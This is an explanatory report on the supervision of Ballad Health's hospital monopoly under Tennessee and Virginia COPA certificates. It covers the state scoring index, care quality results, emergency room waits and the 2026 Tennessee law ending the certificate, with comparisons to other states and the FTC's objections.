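Tennessee's Index gives Ballad a score out of 100 for population health, access to care, and a third category that is mostly about quality. A separate economic part, based on the price and contract rules, is pass or fail.

For fiscal year 2023, Tennessee gave Ballad 93.6 points, an A. In 2024, KFF Health News' *Tennessee Gives This Hospital Monopoly an A Grade* examined how the state had reached that score. Quality was worth 20 points, divided between two groups of measures:

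| Part of the Index | Points available | How Ballad earned them |
|---|---|---|
| Population health and access | 80 | Under separate rules for each category |
| About 17 quality "targets" | 5 | By meeting the targets |
| More than 50 quality "monitoring" measures | 15 | By reporting any value |

Ballad received all 15 points for reporting the monitoring measures and 78.6 of the other 85 points. That year it missed the state's baseline on about three-quarters of all quality measures. Most of these misses did not affect its grade because they were on monitoring measures.

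KFF calculated that Ballad would have scored about 79.7 if the monitoring measures had depended on performance. It would have lost almost 14 of the 15 points and fallen below 85, the score Tennessee considered satisfactory.

Under these weights, poor care had almost no effect on the score. A hospital system could miss every quality target and still score 95 if it reported its data and did well on access and population health. Awarding points for reports was also unnecessary, because Ballad had to file them anyway and could face daily penalties for filing late.

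Fitzgerald criticized the system publicly only after retiring as Monitor, but his criticism carries weight because he had worked inside it. He told KFF that Ballad was like a student who gets 15 free points for writing down any answer, and that it should have to improve on those measures. He also said his former employer had watched its emergency room times closely because competitors would otherwise have taken advantage.

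Ballad declined to comment on the 2024 article. The health department referred KFF to the attorney general's office, which sent the questions back to the health department. In 2025, Ballad told KFF that its quality had steadily improved.

### How the terms changed

Tennessee has restated Ballad's terms six times since 2018. Ballad has to sign each new version, so most changes are negotiated. If the two sides cannot agree on a change the department wants, the department can end the certificate and order the hospitals to separate. The current terms also let the department change the Index measures and their weights without Ballad's consent.

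During the pandemic, Tennessee suspended several of Ballad's conditions and did not score it for two years. The states cut the new spending required for fiscal year 2021 to zero and moved the money to later years, which kept the total at $308 million but delayed the benefits to patients. Virginia also extended Ballad's first set of spending plans by a year. These changes are understandable in an emergency, but they interrupted supervision only two years after the merger.

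A later change made it easier for Ballad to oppose new competitors. For four full fiscal years after the merger, Ballad could oppose a competitor's application for a certificate of need (CON) only if the applicant did not regularly accept Medicaid or uninsured patients. It had to send any other objections to the Monitor, who would forward them to the health department. Since July 2022, Ballad has been free to oppose any competitor's CON application, and it may appeal once to an administrative law judge.

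Tennessee justified the change by saying that the commission deciding these applications should have all the relevant information. Ballad probably knows more than anyone about local demand for care, but it also has the most to lose from a new competitor, and it could already send its information to the state under the earlier procedure. The change therefore weakened one of the few protections for future competition. In 2026 legislators took the opposite approach with a bill that would end the certificate and, in mid-2028, remove the CON requirement for new hospitals in the area, according to SuperTalk 92.9's *Ballad Health COPA moves closer to being dissolved*.

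Other changes are easier to defend, such as the new definition of charity care. Ballad kept missing its charity care requirement, and Virginia's commissioner waived it each year. The old definition included Ballad's losses on Medicaid patients. When the states expanded Medicaid coverage and paid hospitals more, those losses shrank, and Ballad's measured charity care fell. Since fiscal year 2025, both states have counted only care that Ballad provides free or at a discount. By that measure, Ballad provided $65.8 million against a requirement of $45.5 million. The states replaced a test that Ballad was failing with one that it passed, but the old test had penalized Ballad when its patients' insurance improved.

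The most recent version adds an incentive to invest in buildings and equipment. Landsman found that Ballad's capital spending averaged 77% of depreciation, the yearly loss in value of its assets, from 2019 to 2024. Comparable rural systems averaged 103% from 2019 to 2023. The Tennessee Department of Health's *Summary of Changes to the Terms of Certification* (2025) lists a possible adjustment to Ballad's score for capital spending, effective July 2025. Landsman wrote in February 2026 that such an amendment was still under discussion, so the state may have settled it after its effective date.

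### The 2025 revision

In May 2025 the Tennessee Department of Health (2025) announced new terms after more than a year of work with Ballad and the attorney general. The terms had taken effect on January 1. The department did not score Ballad for fiscal year 2025, because the rules had changed halfway through the year and Ballad needed time to collect new data.

KFF Health News' *Ballad Health's Hospital Monopoly Underperformed. Then Tennessee Lowered the Bar* (2025) pointed out that Ballad now needed 70 points, down from 85, to show a "clear and convincing" public benefit. The department says the revision strengthened its oversight, mainly by raising quality's share of the score from 20% to 40%.

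The new weights inside each category give these points:

| What earns points | Quality | Access | Population health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving on a baseline | 32 | 9.6 | 16 | 57.6 |
| Staying close to a baseline | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Keeping Tennessee hospitals open | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Supplying data | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| **Total** | **40** | **40** | **20** | **100** |

The department's claim about quality is correct, and it understates the change. Results on quality measures used to be worth 5 points and are now worth 32. The score now depends on how long admitted patients spend in the emergency room and on two measures of deaths in Ballad's hospitals.

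KFF's charge about the pass mark is also correct. Ballad can earn 40 points by supplying data and keeping its Tennessee hospitals open, so it needs only half of the other 60 points to reach 70. If it scored at least 60 but below 70, Ballad would have to accept changes to its agreement. Below 60, the terms call for the certificate to end.

The department can also raise or lower the score by up to 5% to account for information outside the Index. KFF treated this as 5 points, which would let Ballad pass with 65 and avoid termination with 55. The terms are unclear on whether the 5% means points or a percentage of the score.

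Whether the new test is easier overall depends on how many of the scored quality measures Ballad meets. The table below shows the share of access and population health points Ballad would need in order to pass, assuming it reports all its quality data and receives no adjustment.

| Quality measures met | Old test (85 to pass) | New test (70 to pass) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | Cannot pass |
| 25% | 86% | 90% |
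| 50% | 84% | 77% |
| 75% | 83% | 63% |

The new test is stricter for a hospital system that meets fewer than about a third of its quality measures, and more lenient for one that meets more. In fiscal year 2025 Ballad improved on 10 of 17 target measures compared with the year before the merger. If it did equally well on the new measures, the new test would be easier to pass than the old one.

Those measures, however, compare Ballad's quality with its results in 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted hospitals. Tennessee previously used 2017, before the merger. The change helps Ballad on some measures. Patients' ratings of communication with nurses were better in 2025 than in 2022 but still worse than in 2017, so Ballad would probably pass against the 2022 baseline after failing against the 2017 one.

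On other measures, the new 2022 baseline is harder to meet. Ballad's rate of pressure ulcers, or bedsores, was 1.07 in 2017, 0.20 in 2022 and 0.36 in 2024. The 2024 rate is much better than the 2017 rate but would fail against the 2022 one. But comparing Ballad with 2022 cannot show whether patients are better off than before the merger, which is the comparison that matters for judging the certificate.

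The new Index also gives full credit for any improvement, however small. For 40 quality measures, Ballad still only has to report its results. These include death rates after heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, the three conditions in the mortality study by Chun and colleagues. The department may start scoring one of these monitoring measures if Ballad falls below the baseline two years in a row, but for only two measures a year.

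The revision also strengthened some patient protections outside the scoring. According to the Tennessee Department of Health's *Summary of Changes to the Terms of Certification* (2025), it extended the commitment to keep Tennessee's hospitals open from six years to ten, or to eight if federal officials rejected a planned Medicaid payment program. Ballad would now lose 10 points for closing one hospital, or 5 if it provided approved replacement services in the same county.

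Tennessee therefore improved what the Index measures while making it easier for Ballad to pass. It could have given quality more weight and kept the pass mark at 85. In its summary, the department explains the new score categories only by saying that they follow the state's COPA regulations.

The department told KFF it would not disclose the new baselines until 2027. The first score under the revised Index, for fiscal year 2026, is due in early 2027.

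## What happened to care at Ballad Health's hospitals

In fiscal year 2025, Ballad did better than its pre-merger baseline on 10 of 18 quality measures and worse on 7. The remaining measure was new and had no baseline. Landsman, the COPA Monitor, also told the Tennessee Department of Health that Ballad had improved on 18 of 28 measures of access to care and declined on 5. Of the other five, two only required Ballad to survey patients, which it did, and three had no data.

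These totals count every change equally, however small. For example, one access measure is the share of hospital admissions at which staff screen the patient for alcohol and drug problems. It rose from zero to 0.01%, which counts as an improvement.

The table shows some of the more informative results from the Tennessee and Virginia health departments. Lower is better in every row except the first.

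| Measure | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who would definitely recommend the hospital | 73.7% | 68.3% | 61.6% | 60.5% (2025) |
| Pressure ulcer rate | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.18 (2025) |
| Bloodstream infections from central lines | 0.71 | 0.62 | 1.34 | 0.99 (2025) |
| Infections after colon surgery | 2.13 | 2.26 | 2.14 | 3.17 (2025) |
| *C. difficile* infections | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.18 (2025) |
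| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 adults | 25.6 | 20.9 | 16.3 | 20.0 (2024) |
| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 people aged 65 and over | 72.2 | 57.2 | 34.6 | 42.0 (2024) |

### Safety, infections and deaths

Ballad's patients now suffer fewer injuries and complications on most measures. Pressure ulcers have fallen by more than 80% since 2017. According to the tables published with Ballad Health's *Executive Summary*, Ballad's rate from mid-2021 to mid-2023 was 0.26, compared with 0.65 nationally and 0.94 at seven similar hospital systems.

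Five of Ballad's six infection rates were worse in 2025 than in 2017. The exception was *C. difficile*, a bowel infection. In the year to September 2024, the same five rates were above the national average and the average for the seven similar systems. Sicker patients may explain some of this. After a federal adjustment for differences between patients, only bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) were significantly worse than expected.

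The evidence on deaths is mixed. Chun and colleagues' study of COPA mergers found higher death rates among Medicare patients with heart attacks or heart failure. In Ballad's own records, which cover all patients, the 30-day death rate fell from 3.9% to 2.7% for heart failure and from 4.7% to 4.1% for pneumonia, but rose from 4.7% to 5.2% for heart attacks.

Federal figures are less favorable. They cover deaths from heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, stroke, chronic lung disease and heart bypass surgery, and Ballad's death rate was above the averages for the nation and for similar systems on all six. Its heart failure death rate was 13.4%, compared with 11.6% nationally and 12.7% at similar systems. Ballad's tables don't include this comparison from before the merger, so they don't show whether Ballad was already behind in 2017.

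More patients also return to the hospital soon after leaving. Ballad's overall rate of unplanned readmissions within 30 days rose from 12.0% to 15.1%.

### What patients think

The share of patients who would definitely recommend their hospital has fallen by 13 percentage points since 2017. Ballad Health reports that 90% of patients would recommend its hospitals, but that figure appears to combine the 60.5% who definitely would with the 29.2% who probably would. The same calculation gives about 95% for 2017. The share who would not recommend their hospital rose from 4.8% to 10.4%.

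The decline is clear, but its size is less certain. In the comparison with other systems, 67.2% of Ballad's patients would definitely recommend it, compared with 70% nationally. The 60.5% figure covers almost the same period, so the difference must come mainly from the method. The comparison gives small hospitals as much weight as large ones, which may be one reason its figure is higher, because patients rate Ballad's three largest hospitals poorly. Only 71% to 73% of patients at those three said nurses always communicated well, compared with 80% nationally.

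### Emergency room waits

Tennessee officials say emergency waits are better than before the merger, while KFF Health News reported that emergency room stays had become much longer. Both claims are correct because they compare different measures with Ballad's pre-merger results.

| Measure | Before the merger | FY 2023 | FY 2024 | FY 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee: visits with an "appropriate" wait | 40.7% | 44.9% | 50.5% | 55.7% |
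| KFF: median emergency room stay for admitted patients | 3 h 47 min | 10 h 45 min | 7 h 3 min | 6 h 17 min |

KFF's measure covers only patients who are admitted, and it includes both waiting and treatment time. An emergency room can see patients promptly and still keep them for hours because no bed is free elsewhere in the hospital. This seems to be part of the problem at Ballad, where the median time between deciding to admit a patient and moving them rose from 69 minutes before the merger to 125 in 2025. Ballad blamed the longer stays on staffing and difficulty discharging patients, according to KFF Health News.

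Stays for admitted patients have shortened by more than four hours since 2023 but are still about two-thirds longer than before the merger. This is the more worrying result because these patients are sick enough to need a hospital bed.

Ballad says its emergency rooms outperform those of several well-known hospitals. It bases this on other measures, such as the share of patients who leave without being seen (0.55% in 2025) and how quickly patients go home. The federal government has stopped publishing the measure for admitted patients, so there is no current national figure to compare with Ballad's.

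### Access to care

Three of the five access measures that got worse concern mental health, where Ballad has also fallen behind on its promised spending. In 2025, 20.5% of patients hospitalized for mental illness had a follow-up visit within a week of discharge, down from 33.3%. These figures cover only Ballad employees and some Medicare patients, so they may not represent the region.

Fewer people now live near an urgent care center that is open on nights and weekends. Ballad attributes the decline to a change in posted weekday closing times, from 8:00 to 7:30 p.m., so several centers no longer counted. It adds that it now offers urgent care online at any hour.

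Preventive care improved. Ballad's practices screened 85.4% of the relevant patients for diabetes in 2025, up from 71.2% before the merger.

Ballad says it has recruited more than 800 doctors and other providers since 2018, and that the adequacy of general primary care rose from 62% to 72% between 2022 and 2025. But Landsman reported that, according to the needs assessment, the shortage of primary care providers had grown by 0.2 of a full-time post, while the shortage had shrunk by 29.9 posts in medical specialties and 15.7 in surgical ones. The improvement is therefore clearer for specialists than for primary care.

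One of Ballad's best results is a drop in preventable hospital stays, those that timely routine care might have avoided. Between 2017 and 2024 they fell by 42% among older people and 22% among adults generally, although both rates have risen since 2022. The Tennessee Department of Health partly credits the Appalachian Highlands Care Network, Ballad's program connecting uninsured people with free or low-cost care.

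The network probably explains little of the decline. It had enrolled only 1,700 people by 2021, after most of the decline had happened. The older patients in the figures have Medicare, so the network doesn't serve them. Ballad also credits contracts that reward it and local doctors for keeping patients healthy. These contracts are a more plausible explanation for the decline among older patients.

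### Hospitals and services opened and closed

Most of Ballad's rural hospitals are still open. Ballad reopened the hospital in Lee County, Virginia, that Wellmont had closed. In fiscal year 2023, Ballad closed Mountain View, a hospital in Norton, Virginia, as part of a local consolidation. In its latest decision, Virginia recorded this closure but also praised Ballad for "keeping all Virginia hospitals open."

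In September 2024, flooding from Hurricane Helene destroyed Unicoi County Hospital in Erwin, Tennessee. Ballad opened a 24-hour urgent care center there and plans to rebuild the hospital. Even after this loss, 97.9% of the region's residents lived within 15 miles of an acute care hospital in 2025, compared with 97.3% before the merger.

These percentages don't show which services each hospital offers. According to KFF Health News' *These Appalachia Hospitals Made Big Promises to Gain a Monopoly*, Ballad downgraded the trauma centers at Holston Valley Medical Center in Kingsport and Bristol Regional Medical Center. It also closed Holston Valley's newborn intensive care unit and the intensive care unit at Sycamore Shoals Hospital. Ballad said other hospitals already provided these services.

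Protesters gathered outside Holston Valley for eight months in 2019. Ballad said that closing the newborn unit was necessary and benefited patients. It is now building a larger unit at its children's hospital in Johnson City. KFF Health News' *Six Years Into an Appalachia Hospital Monopoly, Patients Are Fearful and Furious* reports that a 2024 study found the trauma changes had saved lives.

One month after the trauma downgrade, Jeremiah Shane Fields, 37, died at Holston Valley of injuries from a car crash. Federal investigators found that his blood pressure had dropped for hours without the doctor coming to his bedside. The hospital's chief medical officer told them this was a "fundamental failure of basic trauma care." Ballad called the death an outlier and denied wrongdoing in his family's lawsuit. The failure was serious, but one death is weak evidence about trauma care across the region.

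### Nurses, charity care and investment

Nursing turnover fell from 13.8% in 2024 to 12.6% in 2025, the lowest since the merger. Ballad puts the national average at close to 15%. It says it has spent more than $300 million since 2022 on pay, benefits, childcare and training. In 2023, an analysis in an MIT business magazine ranked Ballad last among 200 large health care organizations for nurse satisfaction. Alan Levine, Ballad's chief executive, dismissed the ranking as unscientific.

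Ballad provided $65.8 million of free and discounted care in 2025, up from $58.0 million in 2024. The two systems that merged to form Ballad provided $35.0 million in 2017, or $45.5 million after adjusting for hospital inflation, so charity care has grown by about 45% in real terms. Patients now qualify for free care with incomes up to 225% of the federal poverty level, up from 200% before the merger.

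Ballad has reported figures on this definition only since 2023. Under the old definition, Ballad fell about $191 million short over five years. It also filed thousands of lawsuits over unpaid bills in its first two years. Levine said the lawsuits slowed after Ballad adopted a more generous charity policy in 2020, but KFF Health News found that it filed about 500 more in one Tennessee county after the change.

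Capital spending rose to $159.2 million in 2025, or 128% of depreciation. The simple average over all seven years is about 84%, up from 77% over the first six but still well below the 103% at similar rural systems.

Ballad is better able to keep investing because its operating income rose from $4.7 million in 2024 to $29.7 million in 2025. Landsman attributed the increase mainly to financial management and higher payments from Tennessee's Medicaid program.

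### Residents' complaints and Ballad's response

Ballad's compliance office received no COPA complaints in fiscal year 2025. Virginia received one, about an insurance billing error, and found no breach of its conditions. But these channels handle breaches of the merger terms, while the residents who spoke to reporters were mostly unhappy with their medical care.

Katherine Qualls told KFF Health News that doctors at Holston Valley had offered little hope for her husband Jerry after his heart attack in 2022. She insisted on moving him to a Nashville hospital, and he later received a heart transplant. Bud Hulsey, a state legislator who had supported the merger, said constituents had called him after 12 or 14 hours in a waiting room. In 2022, 14 cardiologists warned that problems in a heart procedure lab at Bristol Regional were delaying procedures for weeks or months. Ballad said the cardiologists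 were partly to blame and that it had worked with them to make the lab more efficient.

Fitzgerald, the former Monitor, said the merger had "probably not" benefited residents overall and doubted that it had prevented any hospital closures. Levine accused him of having "basically defrauded the state" by leaving such criticisms out of his official reports.

Levine said the complaints concerned doctors' medical decisions and had nothing to do with the merger. He acknowledged that quality "went way backwards during covid" but said Ballad was recovering faster than other hospitals. At Levine's request, the head of the Tennessee agency that handles hospital complaints issued a statement saying Ballad was "not an outlier" in confirmed violations.

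That statement is useful evidence because individual stories cannot show how often care goes wrong. But inspectors look for breaches of safety rules, and a hospital can follow those rules while keeping patients waiting for hours. The complaints about long waits are also consistent with Ballad's own figures.

### Why both states still support the merger

In April 2026 the Tennessee Department of Health decided that the merger still benefited the public. It acknowledged uneven quality, poor patient experience, the shortfall in behavioral health spending and the need for more investment. It weighed these against access to rural hospitals, help for uninsured people, charity care, lower nursing turnover and the recent rise in capital spending.

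Virginia reached the same conclusion in May. The state's health commissioner acknowledged that no one could know what would have happened without the merger, but thought it unlikely that either system's finances or quality would have improved. The commissioner gave largely the same reasons the hospitals had given in 2016, citing struggling rural hospitals and duplicated services.

The Virginia Department of Health also credited the merger with a better response to Hurricane Helene. Ballad had to evacuate several facilities, and its central command center could coordinate the response across the region. Two separate systems would have found this harder. Other benefits on Virginia's list, such as childcare centers and a project in which nurses tell their stories, did not obviously require a merger.

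Neither state estimated how much better care might have been if the two systems had kept competing. Virginia's argument is strongest for small rural hospitals, where low patient numbers were a problem before the merger. It is weaker for the large hospitals in Kingsport, Bristol and Johnson City, where the rival systems had more patients to compete for.

### What the merger caused

Dennis Barry, one of the state monitors, told KFF Health News that he viewed the merger as an experiment. It has no control group, so the best available checks are to compare the region with similar places and to see which changes began before the pandemic.

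Tennessee compares the ten Tennessee counties in Ballad's region with similar counties and the whole state, but only on a few measures of population health. Smoking during pregnancy shows why this matters:

| Area | 2014 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballad's Tennessee counties | 25–26% | 8.9% | About 65% |
| Peer counties | 22.6% | 8.0% | About 65% |
| Tennessee | 14.9% | 4.5% | About 70% |

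The smoking rate fell by almost two-thirds in Ballad's area, but it fell just as fast in the peer counties, so there is little sign that the merger made a difference. Drug deaths also followed a similar path in all three areas, rising sharply during the pandemic and then falling.

The merger is more likely to have hurt patients' experience. Willingness to recommend Ballad's hospitals has fallen 13 points, and about 5 of those were lost by 2019, before the pandemic began. The disruption of combining two systems and anger over lost services are plausible causes. However, pressure ulcers halved over the same early period.

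The pandemic is a better explanation for the rise in bloodstream infections, which were below their 2017 rate in 2019 and more than doubled by 2022. Emergency room stays also met or nearly met the state's target for three years before they lengthened, according to KFF Health News. But Landsman noted that most American hospitals had returned to pre-pandemic quality, while many of Ballad's measures were still worse in 2025. Weaker competition could have slowed Ballad's recovery, but so could a shortage of nurses in a poor rural region.

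Infections after colon surgery stayed close to their 2017 rate through 2022 and rose only afterwards. The pandemic therefore does not easily explain the rise, and the merger itself is unlikely to be a direct cause.

The merger clearly led to the loss of duplicate trauma and newborn services, which Ballad closed or downgraded because another of its hospitals could take the patients. It also led to new spending on addiction treatment and children's services, which the states required as a condition of approval. Virginia's conditions included specific requirements for services in Lee County, so the merger deserves some credit for the reopened hospital there.

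Whether the merger saved other rural hospitals is much harder to establish. Levine said it had probably prevented at least three closures. But both parent systems had been profitable, and Wellmont had other bidders. Without the merger, a new owner might have kept those hospitals open or closed them sooner.

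## How state supervision weakens and ends

In April 2026 Tennessee's legislature voted to let Ballad Health's certificate expire in mid-2028. The health department will then stop supervising Ballad, but the hospitals will stay merged. States issued five certificates before 2015, and by 2022 four had ended in much the same way, through expiry or repeal. The fifth, Palmetto Health's, lost its main price conditions in 2003.

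State supervision of a hospital merger lasts only as long as the legislature wants it, while the merger is close to permanent. If supervision ends, the hospitals lose their protection from antitrust suits over anything they do afterward, but they do not have to undo the merger.

The hospital also has more to gain from the end of supervision than any other single party has to lose. Suppose a merger would let a hospital charge commercial insurers an extra $50 million a year, and a price cap prevents this for ten years. Once the cap ends, the hospital can collect that amount every year for as long as it has no competitor, so ending the cap three years early would be worth $150 million to it. The cost would fall on thousands of employers and patients, few of whom would lose enough to justify hiring a lobbyist.

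Supervision can also weaken without a vote. FTC staff warned in 2022 that agencies tire of the work, lose experienced people and move money to other priorities, sometimes over decades. Meanwhile, the hospitals complain that compliance is costly and difficult.

### Why merged hospitals are hard to separate

FTC staff told Tennessee in 2017 that it would struggle with "prying apart an integrated system of 19 hospitals." The FTC's *Tennessee House Bill 2278/Senate Bill 2414* (2026), a letter to a state legislator, repeated the warning and added that antitrust enforcers have trouble getting an effective remedy once a merger is complete.

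Since 2018, Ballad has cut services at hospitals in Kingsport and Bristol that had both belonged to Wellmont. If Ballad were split up, a revived Wellmont would lack some of the services it once used to compete with Mountain States, and it would have to rebuild them before it could win back patients. The split would also require dividing the shared records system, debts, doctors, managers and insurer contracts.

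These difficulties weaken the state's strongest threat. Tennessee's health department can end Ballad's certificate and order the hospitals to separate. If nobody believes the separation would happen, ending the certificate looks less like a punishment. Hospitals in Montana and North Carolina lobbied to have their certificates ended.

### Montana, Maine, North Carolina and Minnesota

In 2007 Benefis Health persuaded Montana's legislature to pass a law that effectively ended its certificate. The state attorney general objected, but the law took effect in 2009. The revenue cap had been working until then, and prices rose after it ended.

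Montana kept the COPA law itself for much longer. The state insurance commissioner's office was still proposing to repeal it in 2019, and the legislature had repealed it by 2022. So for years Montana could approve new hospital monopolies even though it no longer supervised its existing one.

A policy adviser in the commissioner's office said Benefis had used its market power in several prominent disputes since the certificate ended. For example, it was the last hospital to hold out against a program to limit what the state employees' health plan paid for care. This is one official's account, but it is consistent with the price studies. Mark Callister, who had overseen the certificate for the state, warned that a COPA's end "might leave you with a concentrated, but unregulated market power."

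Maine's COPA law limited certificates to six years, so MaineHealth's expired in May 2015 without a new decision by the legislature. The law did not require anyone to check whether the acquired hospital faced more competition than it had in 2009. The hospital's prices then rose sharply. A fixed end date also lets a hospital prepare, for instance by negotiating insurer contracts that expire soon after the price limit does.

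North Carolina's legislature repealed its COPA law in 2015 after lobbying by Mission Health, and Mission's certificate ended in September 2016. HCA Healthcare, a for-profit company based in Tennessee, bought Mission in February 2019. The price was $1.5 billion, according to the Manchester Times' *Trump FTC warns TN against repealing Ballad hospital monopoly*. North Carolina had approved the original merger partly to stop out-of-state, for-profit companies from buying Asheville's hospitals.

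The sale shows how repeal can defeat a purpose unrelated to prices. Repeal may also have made the sale more likely, since a monopoly with no price limit should be worth more to a buyer. The lawyer who oversaw Mission's certificate for nearly 20 years at the state attorney general's office later advised against using COPAs. He cited the scope for evasion and the chance that hospitals would eventually escape supervision.

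Minnesota also repealed its law, which ended the state's oversight of HealthSpan, the system it had approved in 1994. The main price studies of COPAs did not cover HealthSpan, so they cannot show whether its prices rose.

### West Virginia's weakened supervisor

West Virginia's legislature weakened the supervisor while the certificate was still in force. The state's Health Care Authority approved the merger of Huntington's two hospitals in 2016. Soon afterwards, according to FTC staff, legislators halved the authority's funding and abolished its salaried board, removing the members who had approved the merger. The authority also lost many employees, including some who had evaluated the application.

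The legislature then put the authority under the state's Department of Health and Human Resources, which ended its independence. The authority still supervised the Huntington hospitals, but with far fewer people and less knowledge of why earlier officials had imposed each condition. Without breaking its terms, a hospital can take advantage of this by presenting a complicated justification for higher rates to officials who have little time to examine it.

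West Virginia's certificate was due to end in 2024, but it is unclear whether it did. The West Virginia Health Care Authority's *Approved Cooperative Agreements* still listed the Huntington agreement in April 2026. The list has no end dates, so the state may have extended the agreement or left the page out of date. The West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §16-29B-28* (2026) shows that the law authorizing such agreements was still in the state code in January 2026.

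The uncertainty matters to insurers and competitors because the hospitals' antitrust immunity depends on continued supervision. Another bill, West Virginia's *House 4917*, proposed to abolish the authority and end its review of cooperative agreements.

### Tennessee's 2026 law

Public Chapter 904, the law that ends Ballad's certificate, began as a bill on another subject. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 2278 / Senate Bill 2414* originally required the health department to report every year on certain benefits and grants. Tennessee legislators often introduce placeholders like this, called caption bills, and replace the text later. According to LegiList's *SB 2414* (2026), the Senate passed the new text on March 26, the House passed an amended version on April 6, and the Senate agreed to that version on April 16.

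Under the final law:

- Any COPA in effect on June 30, 2028, expires that day.
- Its price limits stay in force until June 30, 2033, or until a new inpatient acute care hospital opens in the area, whichever comes first.
- The attorney general supervises those limits under an agreement with the hospital system, which pays the cost. Neither side can change the limits alone.
- New acute care hospitals in the area no longer need a certificate of need (CON).
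- The attorney general can still enforce state and federal antitrust law.

Almost everything else in Ballad's terms ends. According to SuperTalk 92.9's *Bill advances in TN that could remove Ballad Health COPA*, the terms run to more than 100 pages. They cover quality, access to care, population health, medical training, investment in buildings and employee protections.

Some of the largest obligations would have ended in 2028 anyway. Ballad's ten-year spending program ends on the same day as the certificate, and its promise to keep Tennessee hospitals open lasts at most ten years from the merger. But without the new law, the state could have pressed for further commitments as a condition of continuing the certificate.

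The timing also limits the value of Tennessee's new scoring system. The department will publish one score a year starting in early 2027, so only two will appear before the certificate expires. The review of Ballad's last year of spending would normally happen after that. Ballad is at risk of missing its behavioral health commitment, and the law does not provide for recovering a shortfall that auditors find after June 2028.

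### Price limits after 2028

Keeping the price limits is an improvement on Montana and North Carolina, where regulation ended completely. But a five-year extension may only delay price increases. If no competitor has arrived by 2033, Ballad will have the same bargaining power as it would have had in 2028.

The limits could also end much sooner. Legislators set no minimum size for the new hospital and did not require that a competitor own it. If a company opened a 40-bed hospital in Johnson City, the price limits would end throughout Ballad's system, even though insurers would gain an alternative only for some patients there and not for patients in Kingsport, Bristol or the rural counties.

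Ballad plans to replace the Unicoi County hospital that Hurricane Helene destroyed. If the replacement opened after June 2028, Ballad could argue that the replacement counted as a new inpatient hospital in the area, so the price limits no longer applied. The attorney general could reply that legislators meant a competitor's hospital, a reading that fits the law's purpose better than its wording.

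The law also separates price regulation from quality regulation. That is risky if, as Chun and colleagues argued, a price cap weakens a monopoly's incentive to spend on care. From 2028, Ballad will still face the price cap, but Tennessee will no longer score its quality under the COPA. Ordinary hospital licensing and federal rules will continue, but they set only minimum standards.

How much patients lose when supervision ends depends on how well it worked. Patients would have lost little from the end of the old Index, because poor care barely affected the score. They will lose more from the end of the revised Index, but the state will hardly have used it before the certificate expires.

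### Why the FTC objected

The FTC opposed the Ballad merger from the beginning and generally advises states to repeal their COPA laws. But on April 1, 2026, the directors of three FTC offices warned Tennessee about ending Ballad's supervision, in response to questions from David Hawk, a Republican state representative from Greeneville. They wrote that if a certificate expired when there were no competing hospitals, it would in many ways be "the worst possible outcome for patients," because the hospital would have avoided first antitrust enforcement and then state regulation.

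The FTC's two positions are consistent because Tennessee's options had changed. In 2016 the state could choose between two competing hospital systems and a supervised monopoly. By 2026 there was only one system, and the choice was whether to keep supervising it. FTC staff had made the same distinction in 2022. They urged states with no active certificate to repeal their COPA laws, but advised states with an active one only against approving more.

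A defender of the Tennessee law could still ask why the FTC wanted to keep supervision it considered inadequate. Prices rose after earlier repeals, which is a good reason to keep supervising them. The evidence that supervision protects quality is weaker because it comes mainly from one hospital in Maine.

The FTC's most specific complaint was about timing. Under the Senate's version, Ballad's certificate would have expired in June 2028, while a separate bill would have kept the certificate-of-need requirement for new hospitals until July 2030. For two years, Ballad would have had no supervision beyond its price limits and could have opposed any competitor's application. The agency recommended removing the requirement "in no event later than the expiration of any COPA."

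Five days later the House did so for Ballad's area. The Manchester Times' *House passes Ballad Health monopoly appeal, heeds some of the FTC’s advice* reports that Hawk had sought the FTC's advice on the legislation. The amendment closed the two-year gap, but the department's oversight of quality and access still ends in 2028, and the price limits can still end before Ballad faces serious competition.

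### The case for ending supervision

Legislative supporters presented expiry as a way to bring back competition. Electric 94.9's *Subcommittee approves bill to terminate Ballad Health COPA agreement* reports that lawmakers also expected the change to strengthen accountability. According to Healthcare Dive, State Senator Rusty Crowe argued that without the COPA, Ballad would again be subject to state and federal monopoly laws.

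Crowe was right that Ballad will lose its immunity, and this has some value because enforcers could then challenge a new acquisition or an attempt to force insurers to accept one service to get another. But antitrust law does not stop a monopoly from simply charging high prices. A state needs either competition or price regulation to do that.

Ballad did not openly campaign for the Tennessee bill. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the legislature had created the COPA law and could appropriately decide what came next. Ballad said it would continue to obey antitrust law and would expect "swift and serious action" from the attorney general if it did not. Like Crowe's argument, this reassurance is weak because Ballad could raise its prices substantially without breaking antitrust law.

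The best argument for the law is that supervision had become a poor substitute for competition and that removing the certificate-of-need (CON) requirement gives competitors a chance to enter. The FTC agrees with the second point because, in its view, CON laws raise the cost of opening a hospital and let existing hospitals delay or block newcomers.

However, a competitor with permission to build a hospital may still be unable to run it profitably. Mountain States and Wellmont told Tennessee in 2016 that the region had too few patients to support duplicate services. If they were right, a second full hospital system is unlikely to appear. Otherwise, the states had less reason to give up competition than they thought.

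A newcomer might also take only the most profitable work. Nonprofit hospitals argue that they use income from procedures such as heart surgery and hip replacements to pay for emergency care, including care for uninsured people. A new hospital in one of the region's cities could lower prices there while taking income that Ballad uses to support rural hospitals. This is a tension in the law, since rural access was a main reason for approving the merger.

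Tennessee addressed the problem in a second law, Public Chapter 887, which removes the CON requirement for acute care hospitals statewide from July 1, 2030. The Tennessee Hospital Association (2026) reports that newly licensed hospitals will have to take part in TennCare, the state's Medicaid program, and provide comparable levels of charity care. The association had lobbied for gradual change to avoid destabilizing rural hospitals. The earlier exemption for Ballad's area does not include the TennCare and charity care requirements. A hospital that opened there before July 2030 might therefore avoid them for a time, but few companies could plan and build one that quickly.

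### Virginia's agreement continues

Virginia has not followed Tennessee. In its May 2026 decision in Ballad's favor, the Virginia Department of Health said it "remains vigilant in its active supervision efforts." The state intends its conditions to last for the life of the agreement, except those with their own end dates. The Virginia General Assembly's *Budget Bill* (2026) sets aside $908,202 a year for supervision over the next two fiscal years, through June 2028.

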